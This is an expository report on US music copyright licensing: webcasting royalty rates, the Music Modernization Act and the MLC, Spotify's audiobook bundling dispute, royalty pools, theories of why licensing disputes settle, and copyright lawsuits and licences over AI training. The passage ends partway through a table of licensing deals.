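Suppose comparable private deals range from 10% to 15% of revenue. Under the policy aims, a regulator could choose 10% because a new kind of service needs a low price to survive. Under the market standard, the regulator would have to show that most buyers and sellers would settle at 10%. If they would settle at 13%, the service would have to pay about 13%.

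The market standard sounds more objective, but it depends on finding comparable deals. Internet radio was an early and difficult test because hardly any such deals existed.

### One deal with Yahoo

The 1995 act that gave recordings a digital performance right also created a compulsory licence for some subscription services. In 1998 Congress extended the licence to free internet radio stations, known as webcasters, and told the arbitrators to set webcasters' rates by the market standard. Webcasters could use the licence only if listeners did not choose the songs.

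The U.S. Copyright Office's *Determination of Reasonable Rates and Terms for the Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2002) describes the case that followed. The RIAA, the record companies' trade association, negotiated jointly for the five major companies, as the statute allowed. It signed 26 agreements with webcasters to use as evidence of the market price. It then asked the panel for a rate of 0.4 cents each time one listener heard one song, or 15% of the webcaster's revenue.

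The webcasters proposed 0.014 cents per listener per song. Their economist took the fees that 872 ordinary radio stations had paid songwriters' societies in 2000 and divided them by audience size and the number of songs, which gave about 0.02 cents. The webcasters then subtracted a discount because, they said, airplay helped to sell records.

The panel rejected this model because it rested on too many assumptions and badly underestimated what some stations had actually paid. The panel was also unconvinced that a recording is worth the same as a composition. It found that neither side had shown whether webcasting helped or hurt record sales.

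The panel was almost as critical of the RIAA's evidence, giving little weight to 25 of the 26 agreements. Some webcasters had gone out of business or paid little or nothing, and others had accepted high prices because they needed a licence immediately. Only the agreement with Yahoo seemed to have been negotiated between equals. Yahoo accounted for well over half of the performances covered by the licence, and it could have waited for the panel's decision if the RIAA had asked too much.

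Other webcasters objected that Yahoo was unlike them. More than 90% of its transmissions were relays of ordinary radio stations, so it might have accepted a high price for internet-only music in return for a low price for relays. The panel still used the agreement to recommend 0.14 cents for internet-only programmes and 0.07 cents for relays, which it thought did more to promote records. The Librarian found no support for that distinction and in June 2002 set 0.07 cents for both, which he considered closer to the average price in Yahoo's contract.

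The final rate was five times what the webcasters had offered and less than a fifth of what the RIAA had requested. It is hard to say whether this was a market rate, because most webcasters had refused to negotiate. The licence let them keep playing music until the arbitrators set a price, so the arbitrators had few of the deals they were supposed to copy. The RIAA's own prices also had little basis. Gary Greenstein, who worked for the association at the time, said in the panel discussion recorded by Rosenblatt and colleagues that the economics of early streaming licences were "truly pulled out of thin air". Owners asked for a penny a stream, and when that failed they asked for half a cent. ASCAP's rate court is not allowed to use such early deals to set a final fee, but the webcasting arbitrators relied on one.

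### Small webcasters go to Congress

The 2002 rate applied to each performance, meaning one recording sent to one listener. Radio World's *What Webcasters Must Do Now* explained that each machine counted as one listener, so a family around one computer was charged for once. The panel preferred a per-performance rate to a percentage of revenue because many webcasters earned almost nothing, and a 10% share would force record companies to supply a lot of music for very little money. Under a per-performance rate, the total owed also rises automatically with use.

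A webcaster with an average audience of 1,000, playing 15 songs an hour all year, would make 131.4 million performances. At 0.07 cents each, it would owe $91,980. It would also owe 8.8% of that sum for the temporary copies it made in order to transmit, for a total of about $100,000. If its only income was $90,000 from advertising, it would owe more than it earned, before paying songwriters, staff or bandwidth bills.

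This was close to the position of many real webcasters. Radio World's *Comments About the CARP Rate Announcements* reported that the royalty exceeded the industry's total advertising revenue. The royalty was also retroactive to October 1998, and webcasters had until 20 October 2002 to pay for most of the four years. Small stations had mostly stayed out of the case because they could not afford a share of the arbitrators' costs.

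*Copyright Law* (Jeweler, 2003) describes what Congress did next. One bill would have let small businesses go back to a panel that applied the policy aims. Representative James Sensenbrenner introduced another in September 2002 that would have suspended the new rates for six months. The record companies and small webcasters then negotiated around the clock, and Sensenbrenner said his bill had "placed a burr under the saddle" of both. Within two weeks the House had passed their agreement.

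For 1998 to 2002, the House bill charged small webcasters 8% of revenue or 5% of expenses, whichever was greater. The station with $90,000 of advertising revenue would have paid $7,200 a year, or $7,500 if it had expenses of $150,000. The charge on expenses meant that a webcaster with no income still had to pay for the music it played.

The Senate did not pass those terms. Instead, the Small Webcaster Settlement Act, which President Bush signed in December 2002, authorised SoundExchange, the record industry's royalty collector, to negotiate similar terms that would bind all owners of recordings. Nine days later, SoundExchange and a coalition called Voice of Webcasters reported a deal covering 1998 to 2004, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Copyright Royalty Agreement Reached by Small Webcasters and Recording Industry* (2003). The Act barred anyone from using such deals as evidence in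 later rate cases, so record companies could give small stations a discount without worrying that Yahoo would cite it to demand the same.

The discount created a new problem for stations that wanted to grow. After the terms expired, SoundExchange offered to extend them with adjustments through 2010, at 10% of the first $250,000 of revenue and 12% above that. SoundExchange's head, John Simson, called this a "below-market rate" in Pollstar's *Gigs & Bytes* and said artists and record companies were offering it because Congress wanted it. A webcasters' spokesman replied in *New Deal Offered For Small Webcasters* that the revenue limits would end any small station's hopes of becoming a large one. A station that passed the limit would lose the discount on all its music, much as a growing cable system's royalty jumps suddenly.

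### The case for and against market rates

Congress gave small webcasters roughly what the older standard might have given them. Victor (2019), in *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses*, argues that helping new services in this way used to be the normal purpose of compulsory music licences. He says regulators applying the policy aims often chose rates at the low end of the range suggested by market evidence, so that services such as digital radio could establish themselves. He likens the licence to a form of fair use in which the owner still gets paid.

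Victor thinks legislators have forgotten this purpose and now treat compulsory licences mainly as a way to avoid millions of negotiations. If that is the only problem, a regulator should simply copy the price that negotiation would have produced. He objects that such a price is subjective and easy to manipulate, especially where a few owners control most of the music. The webcasting case supports him, since the arbitrators rejected agreements in which the RIAA had used its bargaining power. Victor had represented a participant in a later royalty case, though he says his article draws only on public information.

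*Copyright's Law of Dissemination* (Jacob Noti-Victor, 2023) argues that low regulated prices can help new distributors enter a market that large copyright owners might otherwise close to them.

Copyright owners answer that a low rate benefits somebody else's business at musicians' expense. Lichtman (2024) points out in *The Seesaw Effect* that copyright licences are ordinarily left to the market, including whether a publisher takes a manuscript and whether a studio films the book. The National Music Publishers' Association contrasts record companies, which can refuse to license Spotify and so negotiate their own price, with songwriters, who receive a rate set by the Board. The association thinks songwriters and publishers should get at least 40% of what record companies and artists get.

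In 2002, broadcasters trying to hold down the price of recordings gave the webcasting panel evidence that helps the publishers. They said film and television producers paid more for the composition than for the recording. The panel gave that evidence no weight, and a song in a film is a different product from a song on a streaming service, but songwriters can at least refuse to license their work for film and television.

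Victor's argument is strongest for a new service that would otherwise fail, and the 2002 settlement suited that case well because it was temporary and limited to small companies. A permanent discount for streaming is harder to justify because the buyers include Apple, Amazon and Google. Still, a market price negotiated with a dominant seller is not necessarily fair.

Congress sided with copyright owners in the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which changed how rates are set for the licence that began with piano rolls. The Act replaced a list of policy aims with a market standard, the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on.

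### Finding the owners

The 2018 Act also changed how streaming services use that licence. Services previously had to handle each composition separately, much as a roll maker had sent a registered letter for each song. Keeley (2025), in *Using Past Legislation as a Template for Future AI Licensing Legislation*, calls the old procedure a paper-based system. He was Congress's lead negotiator on the 2018 Act and on a failed 2006 attempt to reform the licence.

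The main difficulty is that a service knows which recording it played but often not who owns the song. A file may arrive with the singer's name, a title and a code identifying the recording. The composition may have four writers, each with a different publisher, and dozens of other songs may share its title. Someone has to match the recording to the composition, and the composition to its owners and their shares. If a song earns $900 for three writers with equal shares, and nobody has identified one of them, $300 can't be paid out.

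The Act created a blanket licence covering every composition, and a single body to run it, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) in Nashville. Services report what they play and pay the MLC, which matches the plays to songs that publishers and songwriters have registered. The 2006 bill would have allowed several competing agents. According to Keeley, the industry later came to prefer a single agent, partly because of its good experience with SoundExchange.

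SoundExchange does the equivalent job for recordings played on internet and satellite radio. By law, half of the money goes to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured performers and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. SoundExchange takes its running costs out of the royalties, whereas the Act makes the streaming services pay the MLC's costs, an arrangement Keeley describes as unprecedented in American copyright law.

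Services had already accumulated royalties for songs whose owners they had not found. The Act protected them from some lawsuits over past use if they handed the money over, and in February 2021 the MLC announced that 20 services had transferred about $424 million. The MLC tries to match old plays to owners as they register their songs. Money that remains unclaimed after a waiting period goes to the owners the MLC has identified, in proportion to their market share. The largest publishers therefore stand to gain the most from other people's unclaimed royalties, which is an awkward incentive because publishers help govern the MLC.

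### When is a music subscription a bundle?

Because the streaming royalty is mainly a percentage of revenue, a service can reduce its payments by reducing the revenue that counts as music.

Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want to pay songwriters* (2026) sets out the current formula, which comes from a 2022 settlement between the services, publishers and songwriters. For an ordinary paid subscription in 2026, the service starts with the higher of two amounts: 15.3% of its revenue, or 26.2% of what it pays record companies, with the second amount capped at $1.10 per subscriber. It then subtracts what it pays ASCAP, BMI and other societies for performance rights. The rest is the mechanical royalty, which cannot be less than 60 cents per subscriber. The settlement set easier terms, including a minimum of 33 cents, for bundles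 in which customers buy music together with something else.

In March 2024 Spotify began reporting its main American Premium plans as bundles, because they now included 15 hours of audiobooks a month. If a subscriber pays $10 and all of it counts as music revenue, the 15.3% calculation gives $1.53. If only 37% counts, it gives 57 cents, although the part of the formula based on payments to record companies can limit the drop.

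The MLC sued that May, using its power from Congress to enforce payment. Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case in January 2025. Hypebot's *MLC Spotify lawsuit dismissed, bundled royalties unchanged* reports that she found audiobooks were a distinct service with "more than token value", which is all the rules require of a bundle.

She later let the MLC file a new complaint with a different argument, which it did in October 2025. *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says* (Boles, 2026) describes the case. The complaint alleges that Spotify overvalued the audiobooks at $9.99, the price of its separate audiobook plan, and so cut music's share of Premium revenue to as little as 37%. Spotify replies that competitors charge between $9.99 and $14.99 for similar services.

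In September 2026 Torres refused to let the MLC appeal immediately against her finding that Premium is a bundle, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling*. She also rejected Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out. The dispute over the value of the audiobooks was still unresolved.

Spotify told regulators that losing would cost it about €256 million for the first 16 months, before penalties and interest. The publishers' association put songwriters' and publishers' losses at about $480 million by June 2026. Four large publishers, including Universal's and Sony's, have signed direct licences with Spotify. Smaller publishers have less bargaining power and are more likely to depend on the Board's formula.

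The Board is now considering rates for 2028 to 2032. In October 2026 the publishers and songwriters asked for the greatest of four amounts, one of which was 20% of revenue. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rate of 15.35%, and Amazon wants 13.4%. The previous round suggests that these are opening bids. In 2021 Spotify proposed 10.5% and the publishers proposed 20%, and they settled on rates between 15.1% and 15.35%, near the midpoint.

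### Dividing a pool

After working out what it owes, a streaming service usually puts the money into a pool and divides it pro rata, meaning in proportion to plays. Suppose a pool of $10 million covers 100 million plays. Each play earns 10 cents, and an owner with 1 million plays receives $100,000. (Real payments are much smaller. The publishers' proposed minimum for 2028 is 0.4 cents a play.)

If AI-generated songs add 25 million plays and the service's revenue does not change, each play earns 8 cents, and the same owner receives $80,000 for the same 1 million plays. The owners of the AI-generated songs collect the $2 million that the other owners lose. The pool would have to grow to $12.5 million for the other owners to receive as much as before.

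Listeners might instead play AI-generated songs in place of other music. If total plays stay at 100 million and every existing owner loses a quarter of their plays, the payment per play does not fall, but each owner earns even less.

| Situation | Total plays | Payment per play | Owner who began with 1 million plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-generated songs | 100 million | 10 cents | $100,000 |
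| AI-generated songs add 25 million plays | 125 million | 8 cents | $80,000 |
| AI-generated songs replace 25 million plays | 100 million | 10 cents | $75,000 |

Under the webcasters' fixed price per performance, the service would have paid more for the added plays in the second row, and the existing owner would have lost nothing. CD buyers likewise paid for each album separately. With a pool, any payment for a new song comes out of money the service has already set aside, which leaves less for the existing owner.

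Greenstein told the panel that experienced licensors try to prevent this by contract, insisting that the service count only royalty-bearing music when it divides the pool. Background-music companies had already shown the risk. One could hire college musicians to make recordings that it owned, add them to the total and pay outside owners less. If the service in the example left out the 25 million AI-generated plays, the owner in the second row would get $100,000 again. But the contract would have to define an AI-generated song, and many musicians use AI for only part of their work.

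A large owner can also demand a guaranteed share. Greenstein gave the example of a record company with 30% of the market that insists on at least 27% of the pool. If its share of plays later fell to 15%, it would still collect $2.7 million from a $10 million pool instead of $1.5 million. Small owners usually cannot get such a guarantee, and the extra money may come out of their shares.

Fake plays dilute a royalty pool just as added AI-generated tracks do. In September 2026, Sony, Universal and other music companies formed a group to fight people who inflate play counts to collect royalties, according to Law360's *Sony, Universal Join Push Against Music Streaming Fraud*. The next month, Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good* reported that a federal judge in California had dismissed the rapper RBX's claim that Spotify failed to stop bots from distorting payments.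 The judge found that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct. A service that pays out a fixed share of its revenue owes the same total whether plays are real or fake, so artists have more reason than the service to look for bots.

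## Why the two sides settled

A rate-setting body can set rates only once some kind of licence exists. Piano-roll makers, radio stations and cable operators all got one, after fights of very different lengths, but file-sharing services did not. Three law professors explain these outcomes differently, and each explanation fits some cases better than others.

### Competition between distributors

Wu divides copyright law into a part that gives authors a reason to write and a part that manages competition between the companies that distribute their work. Compulsory licences and safe harbours belong to the second part, which has to deal with two kinds of abuse. A new distributor can build a business on works an older one paid for, and an older distributor can use its control of those works to keep the newcomer out.

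In this account, the two sides settle when they expect the same thing from the government. Suppose publishers would collect $10 million from roll makers if they won in court, and the case would cost each side $1 million. If the publishers think they have a 70% chance of winning, they expect to gain $6 million by fighting and won't accept less. If the roll makers put the publishers' chance at 30%, they expect fighting to cost them $4 million and won't offer more. But if both sides put the chance at 50%, the publishers will accept anything above $4 million and the roll makers will pay up to $6 million, so they can settle on an amount in between.

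Wu gives several reasons why the two sides seldom agree on the odds. Major new ways of distributing works appear at most about once a decade, so there is little experience to go on. Courts, Congress, antitrust officials and the FCC may all step in, on different sides. Nobody knows beforehand how well a ruling will work in practice. He sees some value in the long fights, because a government that picked a winner at once might pick the worse technology.

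Piano rolls fit this account closely. By 1908 publishers had lost in the Supreme Court and had failed to get full control from Congress, while roll makers still feared Congress might change its mind. The two sides settled within about a year. Cable fits too, although broadcasters kept hoping to win outright until they lost their second Supreme Court case in 1974.

Radio fits less well because, as Wu acknowledges, no older broadcasting industry was trying to keep it out. Songwriters wanted radio to succeed so that they could collect as much as possible from it. At a government conference in 1925, the two sides agreed that broadcasting could not continue unless stations could get music on fair and permanent terms. They still failed to negotiate those terms, probably because the stations were hoping for a new statute and the songwriters' society, ASCAP, was winning in court.

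Wu puts file sharing in a separate period that began after 1976. The challengers were now often companies that supplied equipment or software to people who copied works without charging for them. Congress gave some of these companies safe harbours and applied anti-piracy rules to the users, instead of setting a fee for access.

### The terms of entry

Copyright law also affects whether a new distributor can get started, which is the subject of Picker's *Copyright as Entry Policy* (2002). In his view, antitrust law is good at prohibiting conduct but has no well-developed rule for when a company must license a rival. That leaves copyright law to set the terms, through court rulings and narrow statutes that reflect historical accidents and the influence of powerful industries. His main example was internet radio. Almost anyone could start an online station because it didn't need a scarce broadcast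 frequency, but unlike AM and FM stations, webcasters had to pay for the recordings they played. Picker thought the rules seemed designed to stop the new stations before they could get established.

He later argued in *Copyright and Innovation* (2013) that new distributors nearly always want a "copyright jubilee", in which existing copyrights would lapse for their own technology. Makers of piano rolls wanted this, and Napster came close to creating it for young people with computers.

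A legislature can let the newcomer in through a safe harbour or a compulsory licence. A company can meet the conditions of a safe harbour without negotiating with anyone, and those conditions do not depend on the value of the works. A compulsory licence comes with a price, which Picker expects to reflect both the value of the works and the political power of the parties. Cable operators received a compulsory licence and YouTube received a safe harbour, while Napster received neither. This account explains what each newcomer received better than it explains why the owners accepted it.

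### Licensing bodies built by owners

*Contracting into liability rules* (Merges, 1996) describes companies that repeatedly need one another's rights. Separate deals are expensive, so the companies create a body that licenses everyone's rights together and works out what each member's rights are worth. Examples include ASCAP, its rival BMI, and patent pools, in which companies license their patents as a package. *Intellectual Property Rights and Standard-Setting Organizations* describes such an industry as bargaining its way from a property rule into a liability rule.

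The owners need to start with a strong right, because otherwise nobody has a reason to bargain with them. Lemley disputes the further claim that parties can bargain away a right to refuse but cannot escape a badly set price. The two-cent royalty on piano rolls and records partly supports that claim, because publishers could not get more than two cents, although they and the record companies often agreed on less.

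Radio is the example that best supports Merges. Songwriters created ASCAP themselves, and it charged a share of revenue that grew with the industry. But the arrangement did not stay purely private. Priest (2021), in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, notes that collective licensing has dominated performance rights for a century, but under heavy regulation. Federal courts set ASCAP's and BMI's rates, a system that *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (2024) calls unusual. Copyright owners needed a court to make their licensing body's prices acceptable.

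The other early cases fit his argument less well. The contracts the Aeolian Company signed with music publishers in 1902 would have shut out competing roll makers instead of licensing everyone. Between 1968 and 1972, cable operators needed broadcasters' consent to import distant stations into large markets, which was close to a property rule. Wu cites a study that found only one instance of consent in that period. He allows that four years may have been too short a trial, but thinks it more likely that broadcasters were trying to starve a rival. A rights holder that can refuse a licence is less likely to grant one to a competitor.

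*Digital technology under scrutiny* reports that Merges later argued against compulsory licensing for digital works because he considered property rights, contracts and voluntary markets just as relevant online. The record companies' deals with Apple and Spotify support his view, but they negotiated those deals separately, and streaming took more than a decade after Napster's launch to become popular.

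### How long the law took to settle

Rosenblatt and Singer measured how long American copyright law took to settle around six ways of distributing music. They count from when a technology became a mass medium. Edison recorded sound in 1877, for example, but they date records from 1901, when factories could produce cylinders and discs in volume. They stop at the last court decision or act that made a significant difference, and ignore bills that failed. The last column of the table keeps their starting dates but uses a different end point.

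| Technology | Start | End | Years | Years with another ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1901, volume production | 1971, federal copyright for recordings | 70 | 8 (1909, royalty for songs) |
| Radio | 1924, national networks | 1995, digital performance right for recordings | 71 | 1 (1925, court ruling on songs) |
| Home taping | 1966, music cassettes | 1984, Supreme Court ruling on video recorders | 18 | 26 (1992, levy on digital recorders) |
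| Digital files | 1999, Napster | 2011, court ruling on online music storage | 12 | 27 (2026, Supreme Court ruling for Cox) |
| Interactive streaming | 2001, first major licensed services | 2018, Music Modernization Act | 17 | 20 (2021, new blanket licence begins) |
| User uploads | 2005, YouTube | 2013, court ruling for YouTube | 8 | 14 (2019, European Union directive) |

Rosenblatt and Singer see a rough downward trend but warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases. One reason they give is that owners stop pressing for new laws when their income moves to another technology. Record companies worried less about cassettes once people were buying CDs, and less about downloads once they were streaming. The entertainment industries have since turned from user uploads to generative AI. The law can therefore appear settled because owners have lost interest, even if they never got what they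 wanted.

The trend also depends on which dispute is measured. Songwriters and publishers won a royalty on records after eight years and a court ruling on radio after one year. The figures of 70 and 71 years describe the separate dispute over recordings, which continues for AM and FM stations. If radio counts as settled only when those stations pay, the total has reached 102 years. Rosenblatt and Singer stop counting at 1995 because much radio listening has moved to digital services that pay.

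The number of years also depends on the starting date. Streaming had only a single-digit share of the market in the early 2010s, so 2001 is early to count it as a mass medium. Counting from Spotify's American launch in 2011 gives seven years instead of 17.

The study does not measure piano rolls or cable, and both weaken the trend. The piano roll dispute was the oldest of these, yet it was among the quickest to end. Factories were making at least a million rolls a year by 1902, and Congress created the compulsory licence seven years later, in 1909. Cable took about 26 years, from around 1950 to 1976.

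The disputes over home taping, digital files and user uploads each ended after eight to 18 years, with a court ruling that favoured the new technology. Those over records, radio and streaming needed an act of Congress and took 17 to 71 years. Congress acted faster on piano rolls, but the main industries had already agreed on most of the terms.

### Six conditions for a settlement

Six conditions seem to have helped the sides in these four disputes reach a workable licence, but four cases with known outcomes cannot prove that any one condition is necessary. The radio column covers payment for songs, and the last column gives the main exception to each condition.

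| Condition | Piano rolls | Radio | Cable | File sharing | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money could repair the harm | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In principle | Interference between radio stations needed permits |
| Use could be counted | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Napster only | Napster could count searches but got no licence |
| A few organised parties could speak for each side | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Teleprompter opposed the cable industry's own agreement |
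| Each side needed the other | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Stations did without ASCAP's songs for ten months |
| Courts or legislators could take something from either side | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | YouTube had legal protection that Napster lacked |
| Technology changed slowly enough for the rules to fit | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | The 1992 levy missed computers |

Publishers and songwriters mainly lost income when others used their songs for free, and a royalty could replace it. Some complaints also concerned other harms. John Philip Sousa told Congress in 1906 that talking machines would stop people singing and that evolution would eventually eliminate their vocal cords. He wanted a royalty, although it would not have prevented this. Cable systems that imported channels used programme owners' work and also drew viewers away from local stations, so Congress restricted advertising as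 well as requiring a royalty. Money could also have compensated record companies for file sharing, though researchers' estimates of the lost sales varied enormously.

Roll makers knew how many rolls they had produced, and cable operators knew their receipts and which stations they carried. Radio plays were harder to count, but because ASCAP's fee was based on revenue, it needed the count only to divide the money. Napster could have used its index to measure demand roughly, but nobody could do that for the later networks. Being able to count use makes a licence practical, but Napster's failure shows that owners may still not want one.

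Trade groups negotiated for both sides over piano rolls, radio and cable, but they could not always control their members. Teleprompter, one of the largest cable companies, complained to Congress that the 1971 agreement had been "pushed down the throat" of its industry, according to Wu. Having trade groups did not guarantee a quick settlement either, since ASCAP and the broadcasters' association fought for almost two decades. In file sharing, the record companies were well organised, but nobody could commit millions of users or the scattered software makers to a deal.

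Mutual need was clearest in radio, where stations wanted popular songs and songwriters wanted the income. When broadcasters found other music in 1941, ASCAP had to accept less. Cable operators depended on the stations' programmes, and by 1966 broadcasters owned a stake in 30% of cable companies, which gave those broadcasters a reason to let cable grow. The dependence was less equal in player pianos, because publishers could still sell sheet music without the roll makers' help. Napster needed the record companies' current hits, and Picker doubts that it would have mattered if it had offered only music at least 29 years old. But the record companies planned to sell music online themselves and saw little need for Napster.

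The record companies also had little to fear from the government. In the earlier disputes, each side could lose something by waiting. Congress might have given publishers full control over piano rolls, or left them with nothing. Courts had made radio stations pay for songs, but the Justice Department was suing ASCAP. Cable operators could use programmes for free but faced the FCC's restrictions. Federal antitrust officials did investigate the record companies' joint online services in 2001, as Picker notes, but the investigation did not get Napster a licence.

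YouTube is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same industry only a few years later. Record companies could not count on shutting it down because of its safe harbour, and Warner Music made a deal with it the year after its launch. The difference in legal protection probably mattered a great deal, although YouTube's fingerprinting software also helped.

Even after both sides agree, new technology can make the terms obsolete. The piano-roll licence lasted because Congress wrote it to cover mechanical copies in general, including records. Cable's formula has lasted too, although it did not cover Aereo. Payments under the 1992 levy on digital recorders were easy to calculate, but computers soon made them irrelevant.

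## Lawsuits and private licences over AI training

Like cable operators in the 1960s, AI developers used other people's work without paying and argued that the law allowed it. By November 2025, copyright owners had filed 56 American lawsuits against generative AI companies, mostly over training (Samuelson 2025, *Generative AI*). A year later, the courts had still not settled whether training needs permission (Williams 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Meanwhile, some owners have sold licences to the companies they were suing.

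### What developers copy

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, according to IP Update. It also bought printed books, removed the bindings, scanned each page and stored the files in a searchable library. It then made further copies of selected books to train its models.

Training software splits a text into words and parts of words, and the model predicts each one from those before it. If a book contains "the dog chased the cat" and the model gave "cat" a low probability after the first four words, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "cat" more likely next time. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can write fluently. It can memorise passages and repeat them, although it does not store the books as readable files.

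Developers generally admit the copying and rely on fair use. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, argues that developers copy books to extract statistical patterns and do not show them to the public. *Generative AI's Napster Moment* (Lyons, 2024) reports that OpenAI compares this to an aspiring novelist reading science fiction. OpenAI also relies on a ruling that let Google scan millions of books for a search tool that displayed short extracts. Developers add that nobody could obtain a licence from everyone who has ever posted something online.

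American judges weigh four factors in a fair use case. The table combines Samuelson's summary of the arguments with the results of two June 2025 rulings on AI training.

| Factor | Owners' argument | Developers' argument | Anthropic ruling favoured | Meta ruling favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Commercial, with exact copies | "Transformative", because the purpose is new | Developer | Developer |
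| Nature of the work | Creative | Useful only as data | Authors | Authors |
| Amount copied | Whole works, several times | Reasonable for training | Developer | Developer |
| Effect on the market | Competing outputs and lost licence fees | Outputs do not replace the originals | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence |

### Two judges in California

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its AI models was fair use. His summary, which the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reproduced, called the training "exceedingly transformative". Alsup ruled that scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with more convenient digital ones. But he found that Anthropic had no right to put pirated copies in a permanent library.

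Alsup also wrote that pirating a book that is available to buy is "irredeemably infringing", even if the developer immediately trains on it and then deletes it. The extract published by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) shows that he did not base the decision on that view. Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to use them for training again, and that was enough for him to rule against it.

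Two days later, in the same court, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Meta had also used pirated books, but he thought this made little difference to whether training was fair use. He was more concerned about what he called market dilution. Someone who wants a detective story may settle for one written by AI, and a human author then loses a sale even if the AI story copies no one's sentences. Chhabria thought famous writers might be safe, but that a flood of such books could stop "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed" (quoted in Publishers Weekly).

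He expected authors with better evidence of harm to win often. The authors suing Meta offered none, so they lost. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, replied that Meta had won "only on technical grounds" (Authors Guild (2025)). That is too kind to the authors' case, which lacked the evidence it most needed. Their other claim, over Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks to download the books, was still pending when Law360 published *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*.

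Alsup rejected the dilution theory, because he saw no harm unless a model's outputs closely resembled the authors' books. Copyright does not normally protect a novelist from new competitors, and human writers also learn from the books they read. Chhabria's answer is somewhat persuasive, however, because no human writer can produce thousands of novels a week. The judges agreed that authors could not claim lost fees for training licences, since authors are not entitled to control that market.

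### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Williams. Samuelson estimates that the settlement covers about 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each. Statutory damages for that many books would have been $375 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per book and $75 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement.

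The settlement compensated copyright owners for past piracy. It did not decide whether training is fair use, and it gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It covered only books with a registered copyright and an ISBN, the number that identifies a published edition, so many writers whose books were pirated received nothing.

In the earlier Google Books dispute, Google and groups representing authors and publishers proposed a settlement that would have licensed future use. Google could have sold access to all books unless their owners opted out, and owners would have received 63% of the revenue through a new registry. The court refused to approve the settlement, and Google later won on fair use without paying.

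### An appeals court rules against ROSS

Rightsholders had a clearer victory in September 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for lawyers. Users typed a question and got back passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how ROSS trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos written by contractors. Each memo paired a legal question with several passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. The trial judge found that the contractors had copied 2,243 headnotes.

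The appeals court held that copyright protected the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS had used a competitor's material for a very similar purpose. ROSS had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

She also pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative, because it only returned existing passages. Thomson Reuters had asked the court not to rule on every kind of AI training. In its brief, quoted in Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, it accepted that such copying might be fair in other circumstances. The decision does not bind courts in California or New York, where many of the most important generative AI cases are.

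The ruling could still hurt other developers. Madigan (2026) takes the rightsholders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes, so a developer cannot assume it is safe merely because its product does not display what it copied. A developer could answer that a general chatbot does not replace a particular novel the way ROSS was meant to replace Westlaw, but that answer would be weaker for a chatbot that summarises the day's news. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision, arguing that the court gave copyright to statements of law that can be worded in only a few ways.

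### Munich and New York

German law has no general fair use defence. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German songwriters' collecting society. It held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, and that the chatbot infringed copyright again when it repeated them to users. The court also held that a European exception permitting copying for computer analysis did not cover the memorised lyrics. In 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, whose software generates songs. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) discusses both judgments. The Munich court is a trial court, so higher courts may disagree.

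The largest American case, still pending in New York in November 2026, combines suits against OpenAI by the *New York Times*, other news publishers and book authors. Esfandiari (2026), in *OpenAI Touts Briefs Backing Fair Use for AI Training*, reports that OpenAI had just publicised extracts from 20 filings that supported its fair use defence. CCIA warns that if OpenAI loses, the company may have to pay for past copying and buy licences for future training. Copyright owners have not waited for the result before filing more suits. Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*, notes a run of new AI lawsuits that month, mostly from music publishers.

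### What private licences buy

Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio, another song generator, in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno the next month. The table describes these and other deals as the companies announced them or the press reported them at the time.

| Deal | What the developer gets | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio, 2025 | Recordings and songs for a new subscription service, which keeps users' creations inside it | Musicians outside Universal |
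| Warner and Suno, 2025 | Music for new models, with downloads only for paying users | Musicians outside Warner |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Current and archived articles, including for use in chatbot answers | Most smaller publishers |
| HarperCollins and an AI company, 2024 | Three years' use of selected non-fiction books, at $5,000 each, split equally with the author | Authors who declined or whose books were not selected |

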